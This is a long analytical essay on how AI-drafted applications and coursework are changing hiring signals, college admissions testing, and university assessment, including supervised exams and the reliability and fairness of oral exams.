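Ordinary employers have no star ratings to judge applicants by, so they look at previous jobs. The insurance company wants trainees, who have had few jobs. If it gives more weight to experience, it will probably favour people who could afford an unpaid internship.

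Recommendations are harder to fake because a former employer has to stand behind them, whoever writes the text. Kessler and Sara Heller of the University of Michigan ran an experiment in which randomly chosen young people received a short letter of recommendation from their summer job supervisor. The letter raised their employment by 4.5% over the next year and their earnings by 4.9% over four years. Some of those jobs may have come at the expense of young people without letters, so the overall gain may be smaller. Even so, falling back on recommendations can help newcomers, provided that any supervisor can write one.

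An employee's referral, by contrast, depends on whom the employee knows. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2018), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, tested this in a recruitment drive in Malawi. Men who could refer anyone mostly referred other men, although they could find qualified women when the researchers asked for them. An employer could therefore correct some of the imbalance by wording the request differently.

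Kessler also recommends networking. A chatbot can send hundreds of letters, but an applicant's time is limited, so spending an hour having coffee with an employee is a credible sign of interest. By Marta and Colin's logic, though, a signal is only as good as the reason some applicants find it easier to send than others. Coffee is easy to arrange for someone who lives in the right city and has a cousin at the firm, so it reflects an applicant's connections as well as their interest.

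In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* (Tuck School of Business), Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Applicants wouldn't need contacts or a track record, but few people would leave a permanent job for a trial.

### A shorter list of colleges

Employers can also let universities do the selecting. In a 2025 survey of more than 150 companies by the recruiting research firm Veris Insights, 26% recruited from a short list of colleges, up from 17% in 2022 (Fortune, 2026). If the earlier survey was about as large, the rise is only just more than chance could produce, but examples from individual employers also suggest a shift. *Elite Colleges Are Back at the Top of the List* reports that GE Appliances used to send recruiters to 45 to 50 colleges a year and now concentrates on 15, and that the consulting firm McKinsey holds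 events at about 20 core schools.

Nobody has shown that AI caused this, and there are other possible explanations. The same survey found that the share of employers who treated diversity as a priority in choosing colleges fell from nearly 60% to 31% over those three years, as political hostility to diversity programmes grew. Drexel LeBow's *College Hiring Outlook 2026 Report* (2026) describes employers who are hiring cautiously because of economic uncertainty, and cautious employers travel less to recruit. Fortune (2024) reported that large West Coast technology companies had been cutting back on campus recruiting since the pandemic.

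By increasing the number of applications, AI may have contributed to employers narrowing their lists. Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026) reports 23 applications per full-time job from the class of 2026, compared with 11 from the class of 2023. Chatbots make applying quicker, but people also apply for more jobs when jobs are scarce. One way to separate the causes would be to check whether employers that used to read cover letters closely have narrowed their lists more than employers that never asked for any, but no such comparison seems to exist.

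The trend is not universal. UMass Isenberg's *The 2026 State of Early-Career Hiring* (2026) reports that more employers are recruiting from community colleges, which offer two-year courses and admit most applicants. It also promotes a recruiting platform that profits from wide searches, so it is no more neutral than the anecdotes supporting the trend.

An employer that recruits only from a short list of colleges inherits those colleges' admissions biases. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, found that children from the richest 1% of American families were more than twice as likely to attend one of twelve elite colleges as middle-class children with the same test scores. Most of that gap came from admissions decisions, including preferences for the children of alumni. An employer that recruits only at such colleges therefore misses many people who scored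 just as well.

### Were the letters worth keeping?

If letters were a poor guide to begin with, employers lose little by ignoring them. Galdin and Silbert's figures partly support this. Among workers hired before ChatGPT, the proposal's score explained 1.3% of the variation in whether they finished with five stars, a correlation of about .11. The correlation for informal interviews is .19. This comparison puts proposals at a disadvantage, because the .19 includes corrections, while the .11 is not corrected for range restriction. Proposals also took only a minute and a half to write and less to read, so they were informative for the time they required.

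Letters also reward things other than ability, because they are easier to write for someone whose mother hires people for a living, or who grew up speaking the employer's language. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which software that corrected job seekers' writing helped them find work without making their employers any less satisfied. Employers had apparently been rejecting people for errors that didn't matter to the job.

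Whether hiring becomes fairer without letters therefore depends on what replaces them. A company that turns to its managers' acquaintances is using a signal tied even more closely to class than letters were. If it can afford structured interviews or supervised tests, its selection becomes both more valid and more consistent.

### College essays and admissions tests

American colleges face the same problem with the personal essay, which applicants write at home and AI can now draft. Cui and colleagues warn that colleges may lack good substitutes for it, because school-leavers have no equivalent of Freelancer's reviews. Selective colleges do have one substitute that most employers lack, a supervised national test (the SAT or ACT), but most of these colleges stopped requiring it during the pandemic.

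Application essays reflected household income even before applicants could use AI to write them. Alvero and colleagues (2021) analysed the essays in about 60,000 applications to the University of California and found that their content was more strongly correlated with household income than SAT scores were. This doesn't prove that readers favoured richer applicants, since readers may have been impressed by an essay about a part-time job. But it makes the essay hard to defend as a way to correct the SAT's bias towards the well-off.

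Several colleges have since restored the requirement. MIT did so in March 2022, and Dartmouth, Yale, Brown, Harvard and Caltech followed in 2024, though Yale also accepts other examinations. The main reasons they gave were that scores predict how students will do and help to identify talented applicants from little-known schools. AI-written essays may have strengthened the case for testing, but they did not start the return to it, since MIT acted eight months before ChatGPT's release.

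There is strong evidence that standardized test scores predict grades at Ivy-Plus colleges. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, compared students of the same race, sex and family background and found that scores predicted first-year grades about four times as strongly as high-school grades did. Disadvantaged students did no better at college than their scores predicted, so the scores meet the ETS definition of fairness.

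Making the test optional also hurt some disadvantaged applicants. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) found that submitting a score raised the chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2% for high-achieving applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds at one elite college. Many withheld their scores, presumably because they compared them with the college's average and not with what the college expected from a school like theirs.

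Critics of admissions tests also have evidence. Allensworth and Clark (2020) followed graduates of Chicago's public high schools and found that school grades predicted who would finish college about five times as strongly as ACT scores did. The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes and different students. Nearly everyone who enters an elite college has excellent school grades, so grades cannot separate them, which is range restriction again. Chicago's graduates had a wide range of grades and went to many kinds of colleges, and finishing a degree takes persistence that a three-hour test does not measure.

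Adverse impact is another objection, and it applies even if the scores predict well. Richer families buy better schooling and coaching, and average scores differ between racial groups, so a college that gives scores more weight will admit fewer students from some groups unless it considers each score in light of the applicant's circumstances.

The Chicago students earned their grades before ChatGPT. School grades depend partly on homework and essays, which a chatbot can now do, so the advantage of grades over the test may already be smaller than Allensworth and Clark measured.

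## Do supervised written exams restore validity, and for whom?

Colleges that restored the SAT went back to a supervised exam to choose their students. Universities face a similar choice about how to assess the students they already have. On 11 November 2026 England's university regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), published research on AI that it had conducted with Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching. It advised universities that "secure" assessment, designed to stop students from using AI, "will often be the most effective".

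### What the English regulators want

Researchers for the Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) spoke to more than 300 students and staff between June and September. According to McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, these included 91 students or student representatives and came from at least 127 institutions, an average of two or three people from each. The researchers concluded that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without the knowledge the work is supposed to show. They also found that detectors are unreliable, students are often unsure of the rules, and universities usually cannot establish whether anyone followed them.

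Conversations like these are good evidence of what worries people in universities. But the researchers did not compare supervised marks with unsupervised ones, so they base their preference for secure assessment on an argument about who did the work, not on a measured gain in validity.

The Office for Students (OfS) published guidance alongside the research because participants had asked how its conditions of registration, the rules that universities must meet, apply to AI. Its *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) describes this guidance as "effective practice". According to McVitty, universities must design assessments that validate students' knowledge and skills, and the OfS assumes that closed assessment is the most likely way to do this. This does not require an exam hall. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) list presentations, performances and practical assessments alongside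 exams in *Making AI work for students*, a blog post with the same title as the research report. They also praise the University of Bath, where every assessment must either exclude AI or assume that students will use it.

The headlines were blunter. According to The Guardian, the OfS had told universities to "return to traditional exams and in-person presentations", and Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to 'protect sector's reputation'* (2026) gave a similar account. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, points out that the word "traditional" appears only once in the report, in a passage about the University of Melbourne. But the newspapers' reading had some basis. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) quotes Josh Fleming, the regulator's director of strategy, calling for "far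 greater use of AI-free assessment", and reports that universities that fall short could be fined. A cautious university may well decide that exams are the easiest way to satisfy the OfS.

Ofqual, which regulates school qualifications in England, has gone further on particular subjects. Its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, promised "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in a speech reported in Dyson's *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (2026). In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), dated 18 November, he said Ofqual would propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three English A levels, which students usually take at 18. He accepted that some coursework is safe and singled out extended writing done without supervision. Coursework counts for 20% of the history A level, so a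 chatbot that added 15 marks out of 100 to a student's essay would add three to the overall result. That could change the grade of a student near a boundary, but the distortion is much smaller than in a university module assessed by a single essay.

In August, the think tank Policy Exchange made the most sweeping proposal, urging universities to end unsupervised remote exams at once and return to in-person assessment, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests 'immediately', urges report* (2026). Policy Exchange also considers such exams a breach of existing rules, according to MLex's *UK universities need stronger exam regulation to keep pace with AI* (2026).

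The figures behind the proposal come from Newton and Draper (2025), in *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations*, who sent freedom-of-information requests to every UK university they could identify. In 2023–24, 93 of 119 universities used remote online exams. Of the 89 that answered a question about monitoring, 61 monitored none of these exams and nine monitored all. Many universities forbade students to consult the internet or each other but did not try to enforce the rule, which rewards students who break it.

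Some of these numbers have become less precise in public debate. The claim that 70% of universities plan to keep their unsupervised exams refers to 47 of the 67 that answered the question, which said in 2024 that they had no plans to reduce the number of these exams. Practice may have changed considerably since then. *The Perfect Storm* (2026), by the universities' quality agency QAA, cites surveys in which the share of students who reported changes to their assessment because of AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 65% in 2026.

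### The objections

Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, calls a return to in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do, in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026). She thinks pen-and-paper exams are a poor test of students' skills. This is an objection about construct underrepresentation, and its strength depends on the course. An exam may cover most of what a first-year statistics module teaches but very little of what a history dissertation teaches.

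Rust accepts that the OfS is right to want trustworthy marks, but he objects to universities treating its advice as permission to abolish coursework, which he thinks would undo decades of improvement in assessment. The e-Assessment Association's *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* argues that universities should make remote exams secure instead of abandoning them, and that exams held in halls can end up testing memory. The association represents the digital assessment industry, so it has an interest in the answer. Its confidence in online invigilation is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that Dawson and colleagues reviewed, which gives little reason to think that remote proctoring catches cheats.

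### What supervision adds

The main advantage of a supervised exam is that the university knows who wrote the answers. Newton and Draper describe a study in which Scarfe and colleagues added ChatGPT's answers to a batch of students' unsupervised exam scripts without telling the markers. The AI answers earned higher marks on average than the students' answers, and markers almost never flagged them. Supervision also gives everyone the same materials and time, whereas a parent or paid tutor may edit some students' take-home essays.

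Exam halls are not perfectly secure, though. In his November letter, Bauckham asked exam boards how they would deal with AI-enabled wearable devices and told them to have invigilators trained by summer 2027 to spot them.

Anonymous marking is another advantage of exams, mainly in schools, where teachers usually mark their own pupils' coursework and exam boards check a sample. Burgess and Greaves (2013), in *Test Scores, Subjective Assessment, and Stereotyping of Ethnic Minorities*, compared teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds in England with the same children's results on externally marked national tests. Teachers tended to underrate Black Caribbean and Black African pupils relative to white pupils with the same test results, so the external test narrowed a gap for these children. Universities can get the same benefit without an exam by taking names off essays.

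How much validity a supervised exam restores depends on how poor the unsupervised marks were. The best evidence from before chatbots is reassuring about unsupervised marks. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) compared the scores of about 2,000 students on 18 courses at an American university, who sat supervised exams in the first half of the semester and unsupervised online exams in the second, after campuses suddenly closed in March 2020. The two sets of scores correlated at .59.

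The exams covered different material, so a perfect correlation was never possible. In the nine courses with data for both kinds of semester, the correlation was .74 in ordinary semesters, when both halves were examined in person, and .63 in semesters with online exams, a difference small enough to be chance. Chan and Ahn also looked for unusual online gains among students who had done badly in person and found none. They concluded that cheating was either uncommon or didn't help much.

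Phil Newton, who co-wrote the freedom-of-information study and wrote the Policy Exchange report, disputed this. According to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), he pointed out that the online scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher overall, and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions. In *Reply to Newton* (2023), the original researchers, Chan and Ahn, answered that the gap was only about 5% in exam marks, and that some courses had introduced open notes, longer exam windows or more multiple-choice questions. They argued that the correlation matters more, because lecturers could correct the inflation by raising grade boundaries.

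Chan and Ahn are right about ranking students, which is what matters to an employer hiring the top tenth. But universities award grades against fixed standards, so the average matters too. If 16% of students would honestly earn a first, raising everyone's score by 0.4 standard deviations gives firsts to about 28% if the boundary stays the same. Raising the boundary fixes this only if everyone gained equally. If only some students cheated, a higher boundary denies firsts to some honest students who would otherwise have earned them.

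Before chatbots, the gap between supervised and unsupervised scores was often modest. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* cites a meta-analysis of 49 studies in which people scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on average without supervision. Some studies found larger gaps, including Dendir and Maxwell's, in which scores in two online courses were 10 to 20 percentage points lower once students sat the exams under webcam supervision.

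With chatbots, students can copy without knowing what to look up. The simple hiring model assumes that cheats' scores average 1.5 standard deviations above honest ones and are unrelated to the cheats' own ability. Under that model, Chan and Ahn's .74 would fall to about .51 if a fifth of students copied this way, and to about .40 if a third did. In their reply, Chan and Ahn accepted that nobody yet knew how ChatGPT would affect unsupervised exams.

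More recent data point towards a real loss of validity in homework marks. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compared homework with supervised exam scores in three mathematics courses at a Chinese-American university. In business calculus, homework still gave some indication of how students would do in the exam, but in the more advanced courses the relationship largely disappeared. Asking for handwritten homework made little difference, presumably because students can copy out a chatbot's working by hand. However, the classes were small, one instructor taught them all, and the study has no data from before chatbots. Homework marks also tend to bunch near the top, which lowers a correlation even when nobody cheats.

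*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) describes a compulsory undergraduate course that replaced a take-home exam, in which students could use AI, with a supervised one. The failure rate rose to 18.4%, from between 2.1% and 5.7% in each of the previous four years. If marks follow a bell curve, that is equivalent to everyone's mark falling by 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations, about twice the gap Newton found in the data from 2020. The researchers treat the change as an association because other things changed at the same time. Some of the additional students who failed may have known the material but not sat a closed exam for years. As with the Brown midterm, the size of the drop does not measure the amount of cheating.

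### What each kind of mark predicts

If supervised exams are better evidence of learning, their marks should better predict what students can do later. Little research has tested this, and it does not clearly favour exams.

Conway, Cohen and Stanhope studied how much former Open University students remembered of a cognitive psychology course up to 12 years after taking it. Coursework marks predicted how much they remembered better than exam marks did. One reason may be that students who cram for an exam forget most of the material within months, while those who spend weeks on an essay have to organise it for themselves. The study covered only one course, however, and its students did their coursework decades before chatbots existed.

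That last point limits nearly everything written in favour of coursework, as well as the Chicago evidence in favour of school grades. Supervised exam marks, by contrast, mean much the same as they did in 2015, though exams still have the gaps in coverage they always had.

Supervised written exams mainly leave out research and redrafting, which matter a great deal in some subjects. The history A level includes an independent investigation partly for this reason. If a course promises to teach research but examines only recall and quick argument, its marks will be secure evidence of a narrower set of skills than the degree is meant to certify.

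Switching from coursework to exams will also tend to lower marks. Richardson (2015), in *Coursework versus examinations in end-of-module assessment*, reviewed the British evidence and found that students generally get higher marks for coursework than for exams, by an amount that varies with the subject. The difference comes partly from help and partly from having time to do better work. A university that switches without changing its grade boundaries will therefore award fewer good degrees, even if its students have learned just as much.

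### Speed and handwriting

Most university exams are timed, but universities seldom check whether the time limit affects scores. In selection tests the effect is often small. In *Effect of Extra Time on Verbal and Quantitative GRE Scores*, Bridgeman, Cline and Hessinger (2004) gave some volunteers 50% more time on the GRE, the American test for graduate applicants. The extra time raised verbal and quantitative scores by about 7 points each on a scale from 200 to 800, well under a tenth of a standard deviation.

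In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test* (Powers and Fowles, 1996), prospective graduate students wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. The 60-minute essays scored higher on average. But self-described slow writers gained no more from the extra time than self-described quick ones, and the 60-minute essays agreed no better with other evidence of the students' writing ability. So a time limit can lower average marks without changing the students' ranking much.

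I am wary of extending this to a typical university exam. The test-makers chose their time limits with some care, and a student writing three essays in three hours from memory is probably under more pressure than a GRE candidate.

Handwriting can affect exam marks through its speed and its neatness. Slow writers put less on the page, and Connelly, Dockrell and Barnett (2005) found that undergraduates who wrote more slowly got lower marks in exam conditions. The group as a whole wrote about as fluently as 11-year-olds do in published norms. The study was small, but today's students have presumably had even less handwriting practice. Graham, Harris and Hebert (2011) reviewed experiments in which teachers marked the same text in neat and untidy versions, and found that the neat versions got higher marks.

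Typing removes these problems but introduces others. Among pupils at a Massachusetts school who were used to writing on computers, those who took a writing test on a computer outscored those who took it on paper by around 0.9 standard deviations (Russell and Haney, 1997). This is a very large effect, but it comes from one school. A follow-up by Russell found that slow typists did worse on a computer. Powers and colleagues (1994) found that markers gave handwritten essays lower scores once they had been typed up, perhaps because errors stand out more in print. When some people type an exam and others write by hand, the simplest precaution is to have all the scripts typed up before marking. That is expensive, so training markers to expect the effect may have to be enough.

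### Who gains and who loses

Results from English schools give some support to the common claim that exams favour men and coursework favours women. In 2009, the first year GCSE mathematics (taken at 16) had no coursework, boys overtook girls for the first time in more than a decade, by less than a percentage point. Girls' lead at the top GCSE grades widened to 9 percentage points in 2021, when teachers decided grades during the pandemic, and was about 6 points in 2023, after exams had returned. But teachers' judgements differ from coursework and may have reflected behaviour in class as well as learning.

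At universities, however, Richardson found that the difference between coursework and exam marks was similar for men and women, and for students from different ethnic groups. If that still holds, switching to exams should not change universities' sex or ethnicity gaps much. But Woon notes in *Rethinking Exams in the Age of AI* that Oxford and Cambridge, despite their long tradition of exams, have been moving towards more varied assessment to reduce gaps between groups.

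Time pressure may explain some of the differences that do exist. In 2017 Oxford lengthened some mathematics and computer science exams from 90 to 105 minutes, partly in the hope that women would do better. Men still received a larger share of the firsts. One year's results at one university cannot establish whether time pressure contributes to the gap, and 15 extra minutes may have been too little.

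For disabled students, the effect of supervised exams depends on the disability and on the accommodations the university provides. Sireci, Scarpati and Li (2005), in *Test Accommodations for Students With Disabilities*, reviewed experiments with extra time and found that most students benefited, and disabled students tended to gain more. Lewandowski, Cohen and Lovett (2013) found that students with learning disabilities who had 50% extra time got through about as many questions on a reading test as other students did in the standard time. With double time, they got through more. Universities commonly allow 25% extra, and often give the same allowance to students with very different conditions, so some students probably get too little time and others more than they need.

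Extra time also does not help students who struggle with the exam hall itself, or whose condition flares up unpredictably. A take-home essay lets them work on their good days. Some students will dislike having to disclose a diagnosis months in advance to get flexibility that everyone had with take-home essays.

Students who write in a second language lose time reading the question and finding words, and they can't have anyone check their grammar. The evidence on adjustments for them comes mostly from schools. *Accommodations for English Language Learners Taking Large-Scale Assessments* (Kieffer et al., 2009) compared seven kinds of adjustment and found that only English dictionaries and glossaries reliably helped, and only a little. Simplifying the questions made no reliable difference. Most of the score gap between these pupils and others presumably reflected what they had been able to learn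 in English, which no change to the exam would fix.

Chatbots complicate the comparison because the same students have gained a lot from AI in their coursework. The OfS heard that AI may be especially useful to students who are neurodivergent or disabled, or whose first language is not English. An exam without AI removes that help, and whether this is unfair depends on the course. Small grammatical errors don't affect a chemistry student's mark, but an English literature degree assesses students partly on their prose.

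Exams can also protect students who are at a disadvantage in unsupervised work, such as the low-income students who used AI less in Chirikov's survey, because nobody can use an AI subscription in an exam hall. Exams also benefit students of any background who follow the rules.

### Which disadvantages come from supervision?

Much of what people dislike about exams is unrelated to supervision, so a university can change those features and still supervise the exam.

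| Feature of a typical exam | How it can distort marks | Can a supervised exam do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tight time limit | Rewards speed, and makes slow readers and writers leave questions unfinished | Yes, by setting fewer questions or allowing everyone more time |
| Handwriting | Rewards neat, fast writers | Yes, with locked-down computers, though slow typists then need practice |
| One sitting | One bad day can decide the mark | Yes, by holding several shorter exams |
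| No books or notes | Rewards memorising | Yes, by supplying the sources |
| Invigilated room | Anxiety, travel, fixed dates | Only partly, with smaller rooms or a choice of dates |

When an exam has a single sitting, the mark depends partly on the student's circumstances that day. Park (2022), in *Hot Temperature and High-Stakes Performance*, found that New York City school students scored about 0.13 standard deviations lower on an exam taken on a 90°F (32°C) day than they would have at 75°F (24°C). Illness and family trouble presumably do more harm to the students they affect. Two sittings are kinder to students and make the mark more reliable. If the exams in two halves of a semester correlate at .74, as Chan and Ahn found, their average has a reliability of about .85.

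Giving everyone more time is also fairer to disabled students, because fewer of them have to ask for extra time. Most students will finish early and leave.

These changes cost money. Staff told QAA they struggled to find rooms for large cohorts, and a four-hour exam with a computer for each student needs more rooms and sockets than a two-hour exam on paper. Extra time and several sittings also increase invigilators' hours. Universities under financial pressure may end up with the cheapest version, the short handwritten exam, with all the distortions in the table.

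A supervised exam lasting an afternoon can let students work with sources and revise a draft, but it cannot replicate three weeks of research. A university can deal with this by keeping the dissertation and adding a supervised check, such as a viva (an oral examination on the submitted work), or by placing a few secure assessments across the degree.

### What students lose when marked coursework goes

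Coursework makes students study during the term. Rust argues against scrapping it, starting from the fact that one of the functions of assessment is to help students learn. A student who writes four essays and gets comments on each has practised the subject four times before the exam. If only the exam counts, many students will put off the work until the last few weeks.

In *The Role of Homework in Student Learning Outcomes*, Grodner and Rupp (2013) randomly assigned economics students to have their homework count towards the final grade or not. Students whose homework counted did better on tests and were less likely to fail, and those who had done badly on the first test gained most. This evidence suggests that removing marks from coursework will harm struggling students most.

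But their students had to do the homework themselves to get the marks. Today a student can hand in a chatbot's answers, get the marks and learn almost nothing, as the falling study times in Rismanchian and colleagues' data suggest. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* cites a randomised trial in which students who studied with ChatGPT answered 57.5% of questions correctly on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5% for those who studied with traditional methods. Only 85 of the 120 enrolled students took the later test, so the exact figure is uncertain.

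Lecturers therefore have to choose between marked coursework that many students will outsource and unmarked coursework that many will skip. A final exam gives both groups a reason to do the work, particularly if its questions build on the essays set during the term. Lecturers can then comment on essays without grading them, and no longer need to work out who wrote them. Students who submit a chatbot's essay get no feedback on their own writing and still have to sit the exam.

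This works only if students believe early enough that the exam is coming and that they cannot pass it unprepared. First-year students are the most likely to misjudge this because they have the least experience of judging their own understanding. A short supervised test in the fourth or fifth week, worth a few marks, would show them how well they understand the material while they still have time to change how they study.

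## Are oral exams reliable and fair?

The Office for Students counts oral exams and presentations as secure assessment, and they avoid some problems of written exams, such as slow handwriting. But they have other problems because the mark depends on a short conversation with one or two people who can see and hear the candidate.

### The revival

Several business schools are bringing back oral exams. The Graduate Management Admission Council, which runs the GMAT admissions test, interviewed ten European deans for a report published in September 2026. According to a press release about the report, ResponseSource's *AI weakens written assessments, driving a return to live exams*, Nova School of Business and Economics in Portugal has lengthened its thesis defences, and Frankfurt School of Finance and Management is reviving oral exams and final presentations.

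Oral exams are also returning outside business schools. Emily Hammer at the University of Pennsylvania pairs written papers with oral exams in her seminars, according to *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026). The University of Queensland introduced a secure assessment policy earlier in 2026. Some of its courses then held face-to-face orals at night or at weekends, which annoyed many students, according to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site that drew on The Guardian's reporting. Mahmoud and colleagues surveyed 56 computing teachers in 17 countries, as well as people hiring software engineers, and found that the teachers were moving towards live assessment too. These examples show that oral exams are being revived, but they don't show how widely.

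### What a conversation can show

The main advantage of an oral exam is that the examiner can ask follow-up questions. A statistics student can get the mark for writing that a result is "significant" without knowing what the word means, but an oral examiner can ask what would happen if the sample were twice as large. Phil Gressman, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, replaced his written final with individual orals in 2020, before ChatGPT, and has kept them because follow-up questions showed him whether students understood the concepts. Alex Standen of the London School of Economics says that orals can show students making connections across a course (Wright and Ji, 2026, *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*).

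Students also have little chance to secretly consult a chatbot when the examiner is sitting opposite them. This protection is much weaker over video, as employers have found with job interviews.

A defence of written work protects less against AI cheating than its supporters sometimes suggest. A student can have a chatbot write her thesis, study it for a week and answer questions well. Her answers show that she understands the argument, but not whether she can find sources, analyse data or write. Nova's dean, Pedro Oliveira, says that if AI wrote a thesis, the defence will make this "obvious in 30 seconds", which may be true when the student has barely read it.

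Examiners also often fail to use the follow-up question well. *The place of the oral examination in today's assessment systems* (Davis and Karunathilake, 2005) reviews the evidence from medical education, where most research on oral exams comes from. It cites three studies, dating from 1966 to 1985, which all found that examiners' questions mostly tested recall of facts, which a written paper can test more efficiently. Examiners may have improved since, but a lecturer who has to cover a list of topics in fifteen minutes will still be tempted to ask for definitions.

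### Why marks vary

A written exam can cover most of a course, while a twenty-minute oral exam covers perhaps three or four topics. A student who revised those topics does well, and an equally good student who revised others does badly. *Oral Exams* (Bax, 2014) cites estimates by van der Vleuten and Schuwirth that reliability is .50 for an hour of oral examining and .62 for an hour of multiple-choice questions, rising to .69 and .76 after two hours.

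The topics can affect scores far more than the examiners do. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, analysed an exam that doctors in Australia and New Zealand must pass to become intensive care specialists. Each candidate examines two real patients, each for ten minutes followed by ten minutes of questions from a pair of examiners. Candidates called it a "lucky dip", and between 2019 and 2022 their scores on the two cases correlated at only .30. Differences in candidates' general ability accounted for 25% of the variation in scores. The cases accounted for 63%, which includes both how hard a patient was and how well that patient suited the candidate.

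Examiners accounted for only 3.5%, and the two in each pair agreed closely, with a correlation of .91. But they discussed their marks before recording them, so the true disagreement was probably larger. *Inter-examiner reliability of the clinical parts of MRCPsych part II examinations* measured agreement between pairs of examiners in a British exam for psychiatrists with 1,546 candidates. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was only moderate on the exact mark, at 0.4 to 0.5, but reached 0.8 on whether the candidate should pass. Examiner disagreement is therefore a bigger problem for a university that awards exact marks than for one that only decides who passes.

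Examiners can also mark candidates on things other than their answers. Davis and Karunathilake cite studies in which oral marks were related to candidates' personality, verbal style and dress. They also quote two critics who wrote in 1972 that examiners were only judging whether a student was "fit to join the club", not measuring anything. Bax describes a study of 40 medical students and six consultant psychiatrists in which more confident students scored higher and what students said was not the main influence on the result.

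### How many questions are enough?

Adding questions or cases raises reliability by an amount that psychologists estimate with the Spearman–Brown formula. If one case has reliability *r*, then the average of *k* similar cases has reliability:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A score on one case combines the candidate's general ability, which is the same in every case, with luck, which changes from case to case. In the intensive care exam, one case with one examiner has a reliability of .25, so a quarter of the variation in scores comes from ability and three-quarters from luck, a ratio of 1 to 3. Averaging four cases leaves the ability part at 1 and cuts the luck part to 3/4, so ability makes up 1 / 1.75 of the variation, or .57. The formula gives the same answer: 4 × .25 / (1 + 3 × .25) = .57.

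The table shows Hoffman and colleagues' projections for exams of different lengths. The last column gives the share of candidates who would get the same result, pass or fail, if they sat a second, equivalent exam. Tossing a coin would give 50%. The column is calculated from the single-examiner figures, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that half the candidates pass.

| Cases per candidate | Reliability, one examiner per case | Reliability, two examiners per case | Same result on a second exam |
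|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .27 | 58% |
| 2 | .40 | .42 | 63% |
| 4 | .57 | .59 | 69% |
| 8 | .73 | .74 | 76% |
| 12 | .80 | .81 | 80% |

The actual exam has two cases with two examiners each, so its reliability is .42. Medical examiners usually want at least .80 when much depends on the result. Reaching .80 would take eleven cases with two examiners each, or twelve with one. At twenty minutes each, twelve cases would take four hours per candidate.

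The formula assumes that luck on one case is independent of luck on the next. This fails if the same examiner marks every case, because an examiner who dislikes a candidate on one case will probably still dislike her on the next. Davis and Karunathilake cite Swanson's estimate that four role-playing cases had a reliability of .45 with one examiner throughout and .69 with a new examiner for each. With eight cases and eight examiners it was .82, as the formula predicts from the .69 for four.

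Better questions and marking also make each case more informative. For structured orals in the British exam for general practitioners (GPs), Wass and colleagues estimated a pass/fail reliability of .7 from one twenty-minute oral and .9 from four with different examiners. The American emergency medicine board gives every candidate seven standard cases, trains and observes its examiners, and adjusts scores for examiners who mark harshly. *Early validity and reliability evidence for the American Board of Emergency Medicine* (Chudnofsky, Reisdorff and colleagues, 2023) reports unpublished board figures that put the reliability of the in-person exam above .85 for the past decade.

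*Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies from medicine and related fields. Reliability in structured orals ranged from .52 to .99, with a median of .75. Most of these figures are Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent marks are within one exam. If an examiner forms a good impression of a student and gives high marks on everything, alpha rises, so some of these exams are probably less reliable than they look.

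Oral exams in university courses may need fewer questions to be reliable than those in intensive care, because questions from one syllabus probably differ less than critically ill patients do. But a lecturer who improvises questions for each student has no reason to expect the exam to be as reliable as a medical board exam with seven standard cases. There seems to be little research on the oral exams that universities are now introducing.

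### Named and anonymous marking

Exam boards can anonymise written scripts, but an oral examiner knows roughly how old the candidate is, usually their sex, and often something about their class or ethnic background. French competitive exams are unusually good for measuring how this knowledge affects marks, because candidates take anonymous written papers and then face-to-face orals in the same subject.

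Breda and Ly (2015), in *Professors in Core Science Fields Are Not Always Biased against Women*, studied the entrance exam of the École Normale Supérieure, one of France's most selective colleges. The orals favoured women in male-dominated subjects such as mathematics and philosophy, and men in literature and biology. Breda and Hillion (2016), in *Teaching Accreditation Exams Reveal Grading Biases Favor Women in Male-Dominated Disciplines*, found a similar pattern among about 100,000 candidates for teaching posts between 2006 and 2013. They ranked candidates by written marks and again by oral marks. Women gained about 10 places in every hundred relative to men between the written and oral rankings in mathematics, physics and philosophy, while men gained 3 to 5 in literature and foreign languages. The difference was small in history and geography.

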